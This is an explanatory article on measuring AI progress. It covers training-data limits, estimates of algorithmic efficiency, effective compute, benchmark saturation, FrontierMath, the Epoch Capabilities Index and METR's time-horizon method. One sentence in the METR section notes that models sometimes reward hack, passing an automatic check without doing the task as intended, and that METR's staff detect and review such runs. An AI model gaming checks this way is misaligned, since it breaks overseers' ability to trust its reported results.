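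If datasets kept growing at their past rate, the largest would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028. By then, a training run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Overtraining by a factor of five would move the date about a year earlier.

The largest dataset with a reliable figure is Qwen3's, at 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the 300-trillion-token stock. If datasets grew 2.4× a year from April 2025, they would reach that size in the autumn of 2027, so the forecast still looks reasonable under its own assumptions. But developers have found other ways to increase their training data, and token counts don't measure any of them well.

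Synthetic data is text that a model writes for training. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, more than Qwen3's entire dataset. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can become more uniform and less accurate, but synthetic data has worked well in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check it. On a graph of dataset size, a model's paraphrase of a web page counts as new tokens even if it contains no new information. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) says that AI laboratories use synthetic data widely, but it does not test how far synthetic data can replace new human text. By contrast, training on the same text a second time may improve the model but adds nothing to the token count.

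Token counts are least suited to measuring the data used in training on tasks with checkable answers. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. The developer buys tasks and a way to score attempts at them, and the model writes most of the text itself as it tries. Counting only the task descriptions would make the dataset look tiny, while counting every attempt would mostly measure how much compute the developer used. Yet Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the past two years to this kind of training.

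A flattening line on a dataset graph would therefore be weak evidence that progress is about to stop. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability but not prevent it.

### Measuring training efficiency

Better data and better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers usually express gains in algorithmic efficiency as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. If a capability takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach one year and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP the next, efficiency has risen 3×.

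The term "algorithmic progress" is somewhat misleading. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that forecasters use it for whatever progress remains after they account for compute, and that much of this remainder comes from better data. Patel and Han tested the idea by combining model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on each combination, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Using both reduced it by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57× a year, so the two gains overlapped a good deal.

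Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good. Many design improvements also made larger training runs possible, a benefit that comparing small models can't show.

Most estimates of efficiency gains come from existing models instead of experiments. The simplest method is to choose a test score, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for a low score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Between January 2023 and early 2025, the minimum fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small ones. Over 26 months, that is roughly 6× and 60× a year.

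Another method is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Epoch AI's 2024 study of language models estimated that pre-training became about 3× more efficient each year. Mertens and colleagues related the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models to their compute, developer and release period. Between the first and last periods, improvements shared by all developers had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or about 3.5× a year measured between the periods' midpoints.

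Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a capability scale that combines many benchmarks. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in one generation share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 each year.

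This calculation depends entirely on 12 Llama models. Using only the first generation gives an estimate of 5× a year, the second 4× and the third 20×, with intervals that together run from 1× to 50×. A smaller k gives a higher estimate, because if compute explains less of the rise in capability, efficiency must explain more. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why the third generation was so different.

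Anson Ho reviews these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gives a personal guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho adds that the guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Basis | Yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Language models, pre-training only | 3× |
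| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | about 3.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, many benchmarks | 6× |
| Anson Ho's guess, 2026 | All training | 10× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Cheapest model at a low score | 6× to 60× |

A forecast's conclusion can depend on which of these numbers it uses. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI could keep accelerating its own development with no additional chips or researchers. The acceleration continued in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates, but in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

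### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The 3× estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the roughly tenfold efficiency gain that came with reasoning models. Catching up with an existing model is also easier than building a better one, because a developer can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the larger model's training compute, so the small one looks extraordinarily efficient. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, but developers don't always disclose distillation.

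Missing compute figures and small samples make the estimates less reliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a monthly trend would imply that training efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, a year. The statistical methods avoid such absurd results but need stronger assumptions. Epoch AI's 2024 model assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. According to Anson Ho, a critic has shown that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

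The deepest problem is that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Epoch AI's 2024 study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, these innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10, and adding estimates from other research brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

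They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at several scales. The transformers' advantage grew with compute. If that trend continues to the scale of 2023, the switch to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between parameters and tokens contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. The product is about 3,400, within a factor of seven of the figure they set out to explain. But the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM experiments, so the total is much less certain than the finding that the gain grows with scale.

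When an innovation's compute saving depends on scale, measured efficiency can rise without any new invention. Suppose the saving from a design discovered in 2017 doubles whenever compute increases tenfold. If developers then increase their compute 5× a year, the saving grows by 5^0.3 ≈ 1.6× a year. Measured efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. For one series of modern models, Gundlach and colleagues calculated growth of 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs and zero relative to ordinary transformers.

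This explanation can't account for all the progress in capabilities. Anson Ho points out that capabilities kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better data and post-training are more plausible causes of those gains.

### Effective compute

Forecasters often combine compute and efficiency into one number, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some starting date. This is roughly how much compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods of that date. If compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year. If efficiency grows 6×, effective compute grows 30×. After three years the totals are 3,375× and 27,000×, so a twofold difference in the yearly estimate becomes an eightfold difference. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a growth rate of 10× a year and calls it conservative.

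The multiplication is valid only if both rates describe the same kind of progress. Combining 5× growth in the largest training runs with a catch-up rate of 60× would give 300× a year, but this figure would not measure progress at the frontier, because distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed for an old capability without making a new one possible. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark on which a score of 50 per cent takes fewer resources to reach every year while the best score stays at 75. The two rates also may not be independent. If part of the efficiency gain comes from running the same methods at larger scale, slower compute growth would reduce both.

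Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, far more than efficiency does. They report that the top models' compute grew nearly 5,000-fold in about two years. If they measured that growth from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the two models they compare, GPT-4.5 would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is several times Epoch AI's highest estimate for any model, so the share they attribute to compute is probably too high.

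Explaining benchmark progress by effective compute is often circular, because analysts calculate effective compute from the benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues, for example, found that frontier models' capability rises by about 0.55 units a year. In their equation, if compute grows 5× a year, it accounts for 0.168 × ln 5 ≈ 0.27 of those units. The remaining 0.28 must come from efficiency, which therefore grows by exp(0.28 / 0.168) ≈ 5.3× a year. Effective compute then grows by 5 × 5.3 ≈ 26× a year.

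If the compute estimates were wrong and compute actually grew only 2.5×, it would account for 0.15 units, efficiency would account for the other 0.40, and the growth rate of efficiency would become 10.6×. Effective compute would still grow 26×. Because efficiency is defined as the remainder, growth in effective compute is always exp(0.55 / 0.168). Saying that scores rose because effective compute grew 26× therefore only restates the rise in scores in different units.

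Anything else that raises scores also ends up in the remainder. If 0.1 of the 0.55 units came from training aimed at the tests themselves, the true efficiency gain would be 2.9× a year instead of 5.3×. An analyst who used the higher figure to predict real-world abilities would be assuming that the benchmark gains were genuine.

Evidence from outside the benchmark trend can avoid this circularity. Experiments can compare old and new training methods side by side, as Gundlach and colleagues and Patel and Han do, instead of inferring efficiency from the progress of released models. Another approach is to measure how well a model predicts text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2 on this measure fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. These results make it very likely that efficiency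 gains are real, but they come from models far smaller than today's largest. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, which would allow a direct estimate for frontier models.

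## Benchmark scores and capability indices

Most efficiency estimates and most graphs of AI capability start from benchmark scores. A score tracks progress well only between its floor and its ceiling, so analysts rescale scores or combine many benchmarks into one index. Both methods need assumptions, some of which can change the trend.

### Floors, ceilings and saturation

A steady improvement in ability doesn't produce a steady rise in a percentage score. One way to see this is with log-odds. If p is the chance of success, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50 per cent and has no upper or lower limit. Suppose the best model's log-odds on some benchmark start at −4 and rise by 2 every year:

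| Year | Log-odds | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 38 |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 38 |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 10 |

Progress seems to speed up and then stall, although the underlying rate never changes. People would be talking about a breakthrough in year 2 and about a limit to progress in year 4.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them, so a flat line at the top of a saturated benchmark is not evidence of a slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A benchmark can also hide progress by being too hard. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, though GPT-2 was much more capable.

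### Rescaling scores

The simplest correction adjusts for guessing. On a test with four options per question, random guessing scores 25 per cent. If s is the score and g the guessing rate, the corrected score is (s − g) / (1 − g), so 40 per cent becomes 20. The formula assumes that a model answers each question either reliably or by blind guessing. A model that can rule out two of the four options and guesses between the rest will score 50 per cent, which the formula turns into 33, the same as for a model that answers a third of the questions reliably and guesses blindly on the others.

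Many charts draw the human score as a horizontal line. A common version also rescales each benchmark so that the first recorded AI score is −100 and the human score is 0, which lets very different tasks share one graph. If the first model scored 20 per cent and people score 90, a later score of 55 appears at −50. If the first model had scored 80, a rise of 5 points would also reach −50. Benchmarks that start near human level can therefore produce very steep lines from small gains.

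The position of the human line also depends on who took the test. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option test of graduate-level science, experts in the field score 81 per cent and skilled people from outside it score 22 per cent. A model that scores 60 per cent is therefore far above the non-expert line but well below the expert one. The non-experts score below the 25 per cent expected from guessing because the test's makers chose questions that most non-specialists had got wrong.

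Log-odds remove the bend in the table above, but they magnify the effect of luck on scores near 0% or 100%. FrontierMath's hardest tier has 43 problems. Going from 21 correct answers to 22 adds 0.09 to the log-odds, while going from 41 to 42 adds 0.72, nearly eight times as much. In the example above, getting that 42nd problem right would look like more than four months of progress. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to replace it with a lower value.

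### Leaked questions, test settings and all-or-nothing scoring

Benchmark scores can overstate capability because developers train on much of the public web, where people post and discuss test questions. Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of a test's questions without having seen them, but a fifth of the questions were in its training data with their answers. If it gets all of those right, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52 per cent. Questions usually spread over time, so newer models gain more from leaks and the trend becomes too steep. An equal leak at every date would mostly just move the line up.

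Even when no benchmark questions have leaked, developers can also inflate a score by training on very similar ones. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than developers of closed models. If so, benchmark graphs make open-weight models look closer to the best closed ones than they are.

A model's score also depends on how the test is run. Anthropic reported a GPQA Diamond score of 65 per cent for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55 per cent, averaged over 16 runs. The gap can be much larger when one tester gives the model better tools. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* contrasts two results for OpenAI's o3-mini, which solved over 32 per cent of FrontierMath when OpenAI tested it with a prompt to use Python, but 11 per cent in Epoch AI's set-up. A graph that switched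 from one tester's results to the other's could show a threefold gain or loss with no change in the model.

All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual gains look sudden. Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake means failure. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 50 to 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent, the score rises from about 0.1 to 0.6, 3, 11 and 35 per cent. Raising p from 90 to 100 per cent adds the remaining 65 points. Someone who saw only the task scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly. Partial credit would show the steady improvement, but it would overstate how useful the model is to someone who needs the whole task done.

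### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is the clearest recent example of saturation. Epoch AI had mathematicians write several hundred original problems, and OpenAI supports the project. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems, which makes leaks less likely.

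When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, every model scored under 2 per cent (Digital Applied, 2026). By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached about 88 per cent on Tier 4. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a Tier 4 score of 98 per cent and describes the test as saturated. GPT-6 Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

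| Date | Model | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | All models tested | Original | under 2% |
| January 2025 | o3-mini, tested by Epoch AI | Original | 11% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Original | 19% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected, Tier 4 only | about 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected, Tier 4 only | 98% |

These scores don't form a single series. Two of the models are small, and the last two rows are for a harder set of problems. The test also changed, because a large share of the original problems turned out to be faulty.

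Epoch AI originally reviewed a random sample of FrontierMath problems a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and a corrected version came out in June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed across all tiers, together 42 per cent of the original 350. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives 338 problems in the new version, 295 in Tiers 1-3 and 43 in Tier 4.

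Faulty problems lower the highest possible score on a test. With 42 per cent of the answers wrong, a flawless mathematician would score about 58 per cent, and a graph of improving models would flatten out there. An analyst who knows the error rate can correct for this by dividing a model's score by the highest possible score, but the result depends heavily on that rate. GPT-5 mini's 19 per cent, which had already been on the graphs for ten months, becomes 20 per cent if 5 per cent of the problems are faulty, and 33 per cent at the 43 per cent error rate that Epoch AI now uses for the original Tiers 1 to 3.

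The rise is still much too large for these faults to explain. Dividing the initial 2 per cent by 0.57 gives 3.5 per cent, or −3.3 in log-odds. Claude Fable 5's 88 per cent is 2.0 in log-odds, and GPT-6 Astra's 98 per cent is 3.9. So log-odds rose by at least 3.3 a year up to June 2026 and by at least 3.9 a year up to September, compared with 2 in the invented example. The rise between June and September is the least certain part, since a score of 98 per cent on 43 problems leaves about one unsolved.

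Epoch AI has already released a harder test. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a set of 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. AI systems must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, and a program checks the proofs. Because the problems were unsolved, there is no answer key that could leak or contain errors. But the highest achievable score is unknown, since some of the problems may be beyond any system on that budget.

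### How an index joins benchmarks

Replacing each saturated benchmark with a harder one leaves a pile of short graphs. Educational testing has the same problem when students sit different exams, and its solution is item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this to AI models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

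score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When C equals D, the model's expected score on the benchmark is 50 per cent. The slope α, which differs between benchmarks, sets how quickly that score changes as C moves away from D.

Epoch AI's documentation compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope (α) of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability score of 140 should get 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI, and one at 150 should get 59 and 72 per cent. Raising a benchmark score from 20 to 80 per cent takes 2 × ln 4 / α points of capability, which is about 35 for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar strength better but saturates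 sooner.

An example with three invented models shows how overlapping tests put everything on one scale. Alder is an old model, Birch a newer one and Cedar the newest. The example uses two tests, each with a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 27% | not tested |
| Birch | 88% | 12% |
| Cedar | not tested | 73% |

Solving the formula for C gives C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α, where p is the score. If we set the easy test's difficulty at 100, Alder's score of 27 per cent puts its capability 10 points lower, at 90, and Birch's score of 88 per cent puts its capability 20 points higher, at 120. Birch scored 12 per cent on the hard test, so that test's difficulty must be 20 points above Birch's capability, at 140. Cedar scored 73 per cent on the hard test, which puts its capability at 150. Cedar is therefore 60 points above Alder, though they never took the same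 test. Neither test alone could have measured this gap, because Cedar would have scored over 99 per cent on the easy test and Alder would have scored under 1 per cent on the hard one.

The comparison depends entirely on Birch. If Birch had scored 5 per cent on the hard test instead of 12, Cedar would be at 159. The example also assumes the slopes are known, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them too. Four scores are too few to determine three capabilities, two difficulties and two slopes, so an index needs many models that have each taken several tests.

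Ho and colleagues, whose method is the basis of the ECI, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fitted the formula by least squares, which minimizes the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. Like METR's method, theirs uses no release dates. Frontier models gained 0.55 units a year on this scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65.

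A single number per model predicted individual scores fairly well, explaining an average of 81 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. However, the errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because most models still score close to zero on them, where the curve relating capability to score is flat.

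### What the ECI shows

The ECI has grown from nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch to 59, and it now covers 264 models. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release and another to 10 record-setting models of the older kind. The reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the others 6. The two ends of each series give almost the same rates:

| Series | First model | Last model | Gain | Years | Points per year |
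|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | o1-mini, September 2024: 136.6 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026: 162.5 | 25.8 | 1.74 | 14.9 |
| Other | GPT-4, March 2023: 126.2 | GPT-4.5, February 2025: 137.6 | 11.4 | 1.96 | 5.8 |

The slower rate is less certain because it depends on GPT-4 as the starting point. GPT-4 was so far ahead at release that the record rose by only 0.3 points in the next year, when Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, models without reasoning gained about 11 points a year. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. The slower rate would be 8.6 points a year if measured from the low end of that interval and 3.9 if measured from the high end.

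The comparison is also mostly between an earlier and a later period, because Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Anything else that changed around the end of 2024 would also show up as a difference between the two groups. The reasoning line largely describes one company, since OpenAI made 10 of the 13 models on it.

Progress since the summer has been uneven. No model beat Claude Fable 5 in July or August 2026, while the trend line rose to 165. GPT-6 Astra then set a new record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. The earlier trend predicted 168 for that date, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 174, so the score is at the top of the predicted range. Bogaart and colleagues call it notable but stress that it is only one data point.

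The scale of these numbers is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 therefore means that its lead over GPT-5 is 1.2 times GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not that it is 16 per cent better than GPT-5 in any useful sense. A growth rate of 14 points a year equals 0.7 of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 every year. Comparing the two growth rates doesn't depend on the choice of unit, but it does assume that a point represents the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale.

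### Missing scores and the choice of benchmarks

Most models have taken only a few of the tests, so Ho and colleagues' 1,324 scores fill about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations of model and benchmark. The gaps are not random, because testers mostly give new models hard tests and rarely go back to run old models on new tests or new models on old ones. Comparing models from 2023 and 2026 therefore depends on a chain of models released in between, each of which took both older and newer tests.

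To limit the effect of uninformative scores, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent after rescaling. This works as long as enough benchmarks remain difficult for the best models. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent or more on several tests at its launch, and such a model has few informative scores until new benchmarks come out.

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, but the list in its *Included benchmarks* still leans towards tests that are easy to score. Of the 13 tests it runs itself, six are in mathematics, including four versions or tiers of FrontierMath. Another 14 sets of scores come from developers, who may publish only their good results. Epoch AI's own tests and independent leaderboards reduce this bias because their results are published whether or not they are good.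 METR's time horizon is also one of the 59 benchmarks, so the ECI and the METR graph are not fully independent evidence.

When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI uses the highest. This is reasonable for measuring the most a model can do, but luck raises the highest of many scores more than the highest of a few. Reasoning models can often run at several effort levels, whereas older models had just one, so using the highest score probably adds a little to the measured growth, though nobody seems to have estimated how much.

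Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering at its release, while Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering with 167. These indices are good for comparing models but can't show which field is advancing faster, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains. Even if mathematics were improving twice as fast as software engineering, the two indices would rise at the same overall pace.

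### The November 2026 revision

Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so a model's ECI can change even if nobody has tested it again. It can also change when Epoch AI revises its method. In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced least squares with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best value. A model's ECI is now the average of the plausible values for its capability. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the revision moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. GPT-6 Astra, which Lee put at 166 overall, was at 169 by the time of their report.

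The main benefit is that Epoch AI can now estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72 per cent probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 per cent probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A chart that only ranked the three models would not show that the first comparison is much less certain than the second.

The new method also treats random variation differently. Each benchmark has its own noise level, σ_b, which is the typical scatter of scores around an expected score of 50 per cent. For an expected score μ, the scatter is

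2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)),

which shrinks towards the floor and the ceiling. If σ_b is 10 points, the scatter is 10 points at an expected score of 50 per cent and 4.4 points at 95.

High scores measure capability less precisely than middling ones, because the curve flattens faster than the scatter shrinks. Dividing the scatter by the steepness of the curve, αμ(1 − μ), gives the approximate error in capability from a single score. With a slope α of 0.1, the error is 4 ECI points at a score of 50 per cent, 9 at 95 and 20 at 99. *A benchmark is a sensor* makes the general point that a benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise together determine how precisely it can measure a model.

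Epoch AI describes the scatter with a beta distribution, which can't produce scores of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, so it replaces these with 0.1 and 99.9 per cent. The choice of replacement values could matter a good deal. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9 per cent implies a capability 69 points above the test's difficulty, but 99 per cent implies only 46. The real effect is smaller because a model's ECI also depends on its other scores. Tim H (2026) objected to this sensitivity in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, two weeks after the change. The objection applies most to the newest models. For instance, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking test that is part of the ECI.

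### Four abilities instead of one

One number per model can't describe every pattern of scores. Most people do almost perfectly on visual and abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but no better than guessing on GPQA, and many AI models show the opposite pattern. If capability were a single number, the group with the higher number would be ahead on both.

In 2026 researchers outside Epoch AI extended the index to four abilities and added groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers. Each benchmark gives a weight to each ability, and the expected score depends on the weighted sum, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

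| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks, freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | Early reading and common-sense tests | Unknown, as nobody has run them on recent models |

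This version predicted withheld scores much better than a single number did. It also fits the human results in a way the ECI can't. But it needs far more data, and scores fill only 6 per cent of the grid of test-takers and benchmarks, or about six per test-taker. At first, repeated runs of the same analysis produced different sets of abilities.

The runs agreed on the four abilities only after the researchers added two assumptions. One was that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and committees at least as good as their members. The other was that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last, with a larger improvement expected when more time has passed between them. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence.

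Because of the second assumption, the four-ability index is more useful for showing where models are strong or weak than for measuring how fast they are improving. The ECI uses no dates, so its upward trend comes from the scores alone. The four-ability index starts from the assumption that newer models are better, and with so few scores per model, that assumption could account for part of the rise.

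## Task length as a measure of capability

METR's time horizon measures AI capability on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its unit is the time a skilled person would need for the same work, which is more familiar than the points of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a gain of ten means little outside the index.

### From human times to a trend line

METR first times professionals, whom it pays to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 32 minutes, another takes 128 and a third gives up, the length is √(32 × 128) = 64 minutes. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time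 someone took while checking the task for faults.

Next, the model attempts every task six times. A program called a scaffold lets it use tools and see the results, up to a limit on time and tokens. METR checks for reward hacking, in which a model passes the automatic check without doing the task as intended. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before anyone changes a score.

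METR then fits a curve of success against the logarithm of task length. The curve has the form

chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the task's length for people, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the S-shaped one from the ECI formula, and σ(0) is 50 per cent, so the model has an even chance when t = h. Unlike the ECI, this method takes the difficulty of each task from the human times instead of estimating it from the models' scores.

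Suppose an invented model attempts five tasks:

| Time for people | Successful runs | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 6 of 6 | 99% |
| 16 minutes | 5 of 6 | 91% |
| 64 minutes | 4 of 6 | 58% |
| 256 minutes | 1 of 6 | 16% |
| 1,024 minutes | 0 of 6 | 3% |

The best-fitting curve has β ≈ 1 and crosses 50 per cent at 81 minutes, which is the model's time horizon. METR does the same with many more tasks and weights some more heavily than others.

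The last step is to plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic axis against its release date and fit a straight line. If one model had a horizon of 81 minutes and a model released ten months later had a horizon of 324 minutes, the horizon would have doubled twice, or once every five months.

METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is 30 minutes in the example. It comes from the same curve, so extra successes on long tasks can lower it. Suppose the invented model had succeeded twice on the 1,024-minute task and everything else had stayed the same. Its 50% horizon would rise from 81 minutes to 141, but its 80% horizon would fall from 30 minutes to 24, because the two extra successes flatten the curve and so lower the predicted success rate on short tasks.

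In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) acknowledged this problem and said a more flexible curve would be better. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. The 80% trend therefore only weakly confirms the 50% trend. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate.

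### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. An agent that runs unattended all night could also have a short horizon if it fails at the tasks it attempts.

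A model with a two-hour time horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help a user only with tasks in the last group, and a task's length alone wouldn't show which group it was in.

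A task counts as long only if it can't easily be split up. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair exposes a new fault and choosing the next step requires knowing what has already failed.

The human times also come from people who are new to the material, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project may need much less time. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so readers can't infer which jobs a model could do from a horizon measured on software tasks.

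### The original study and the January 2026 revision

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with 170 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon at that point, about an hour. In METR's data, the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.
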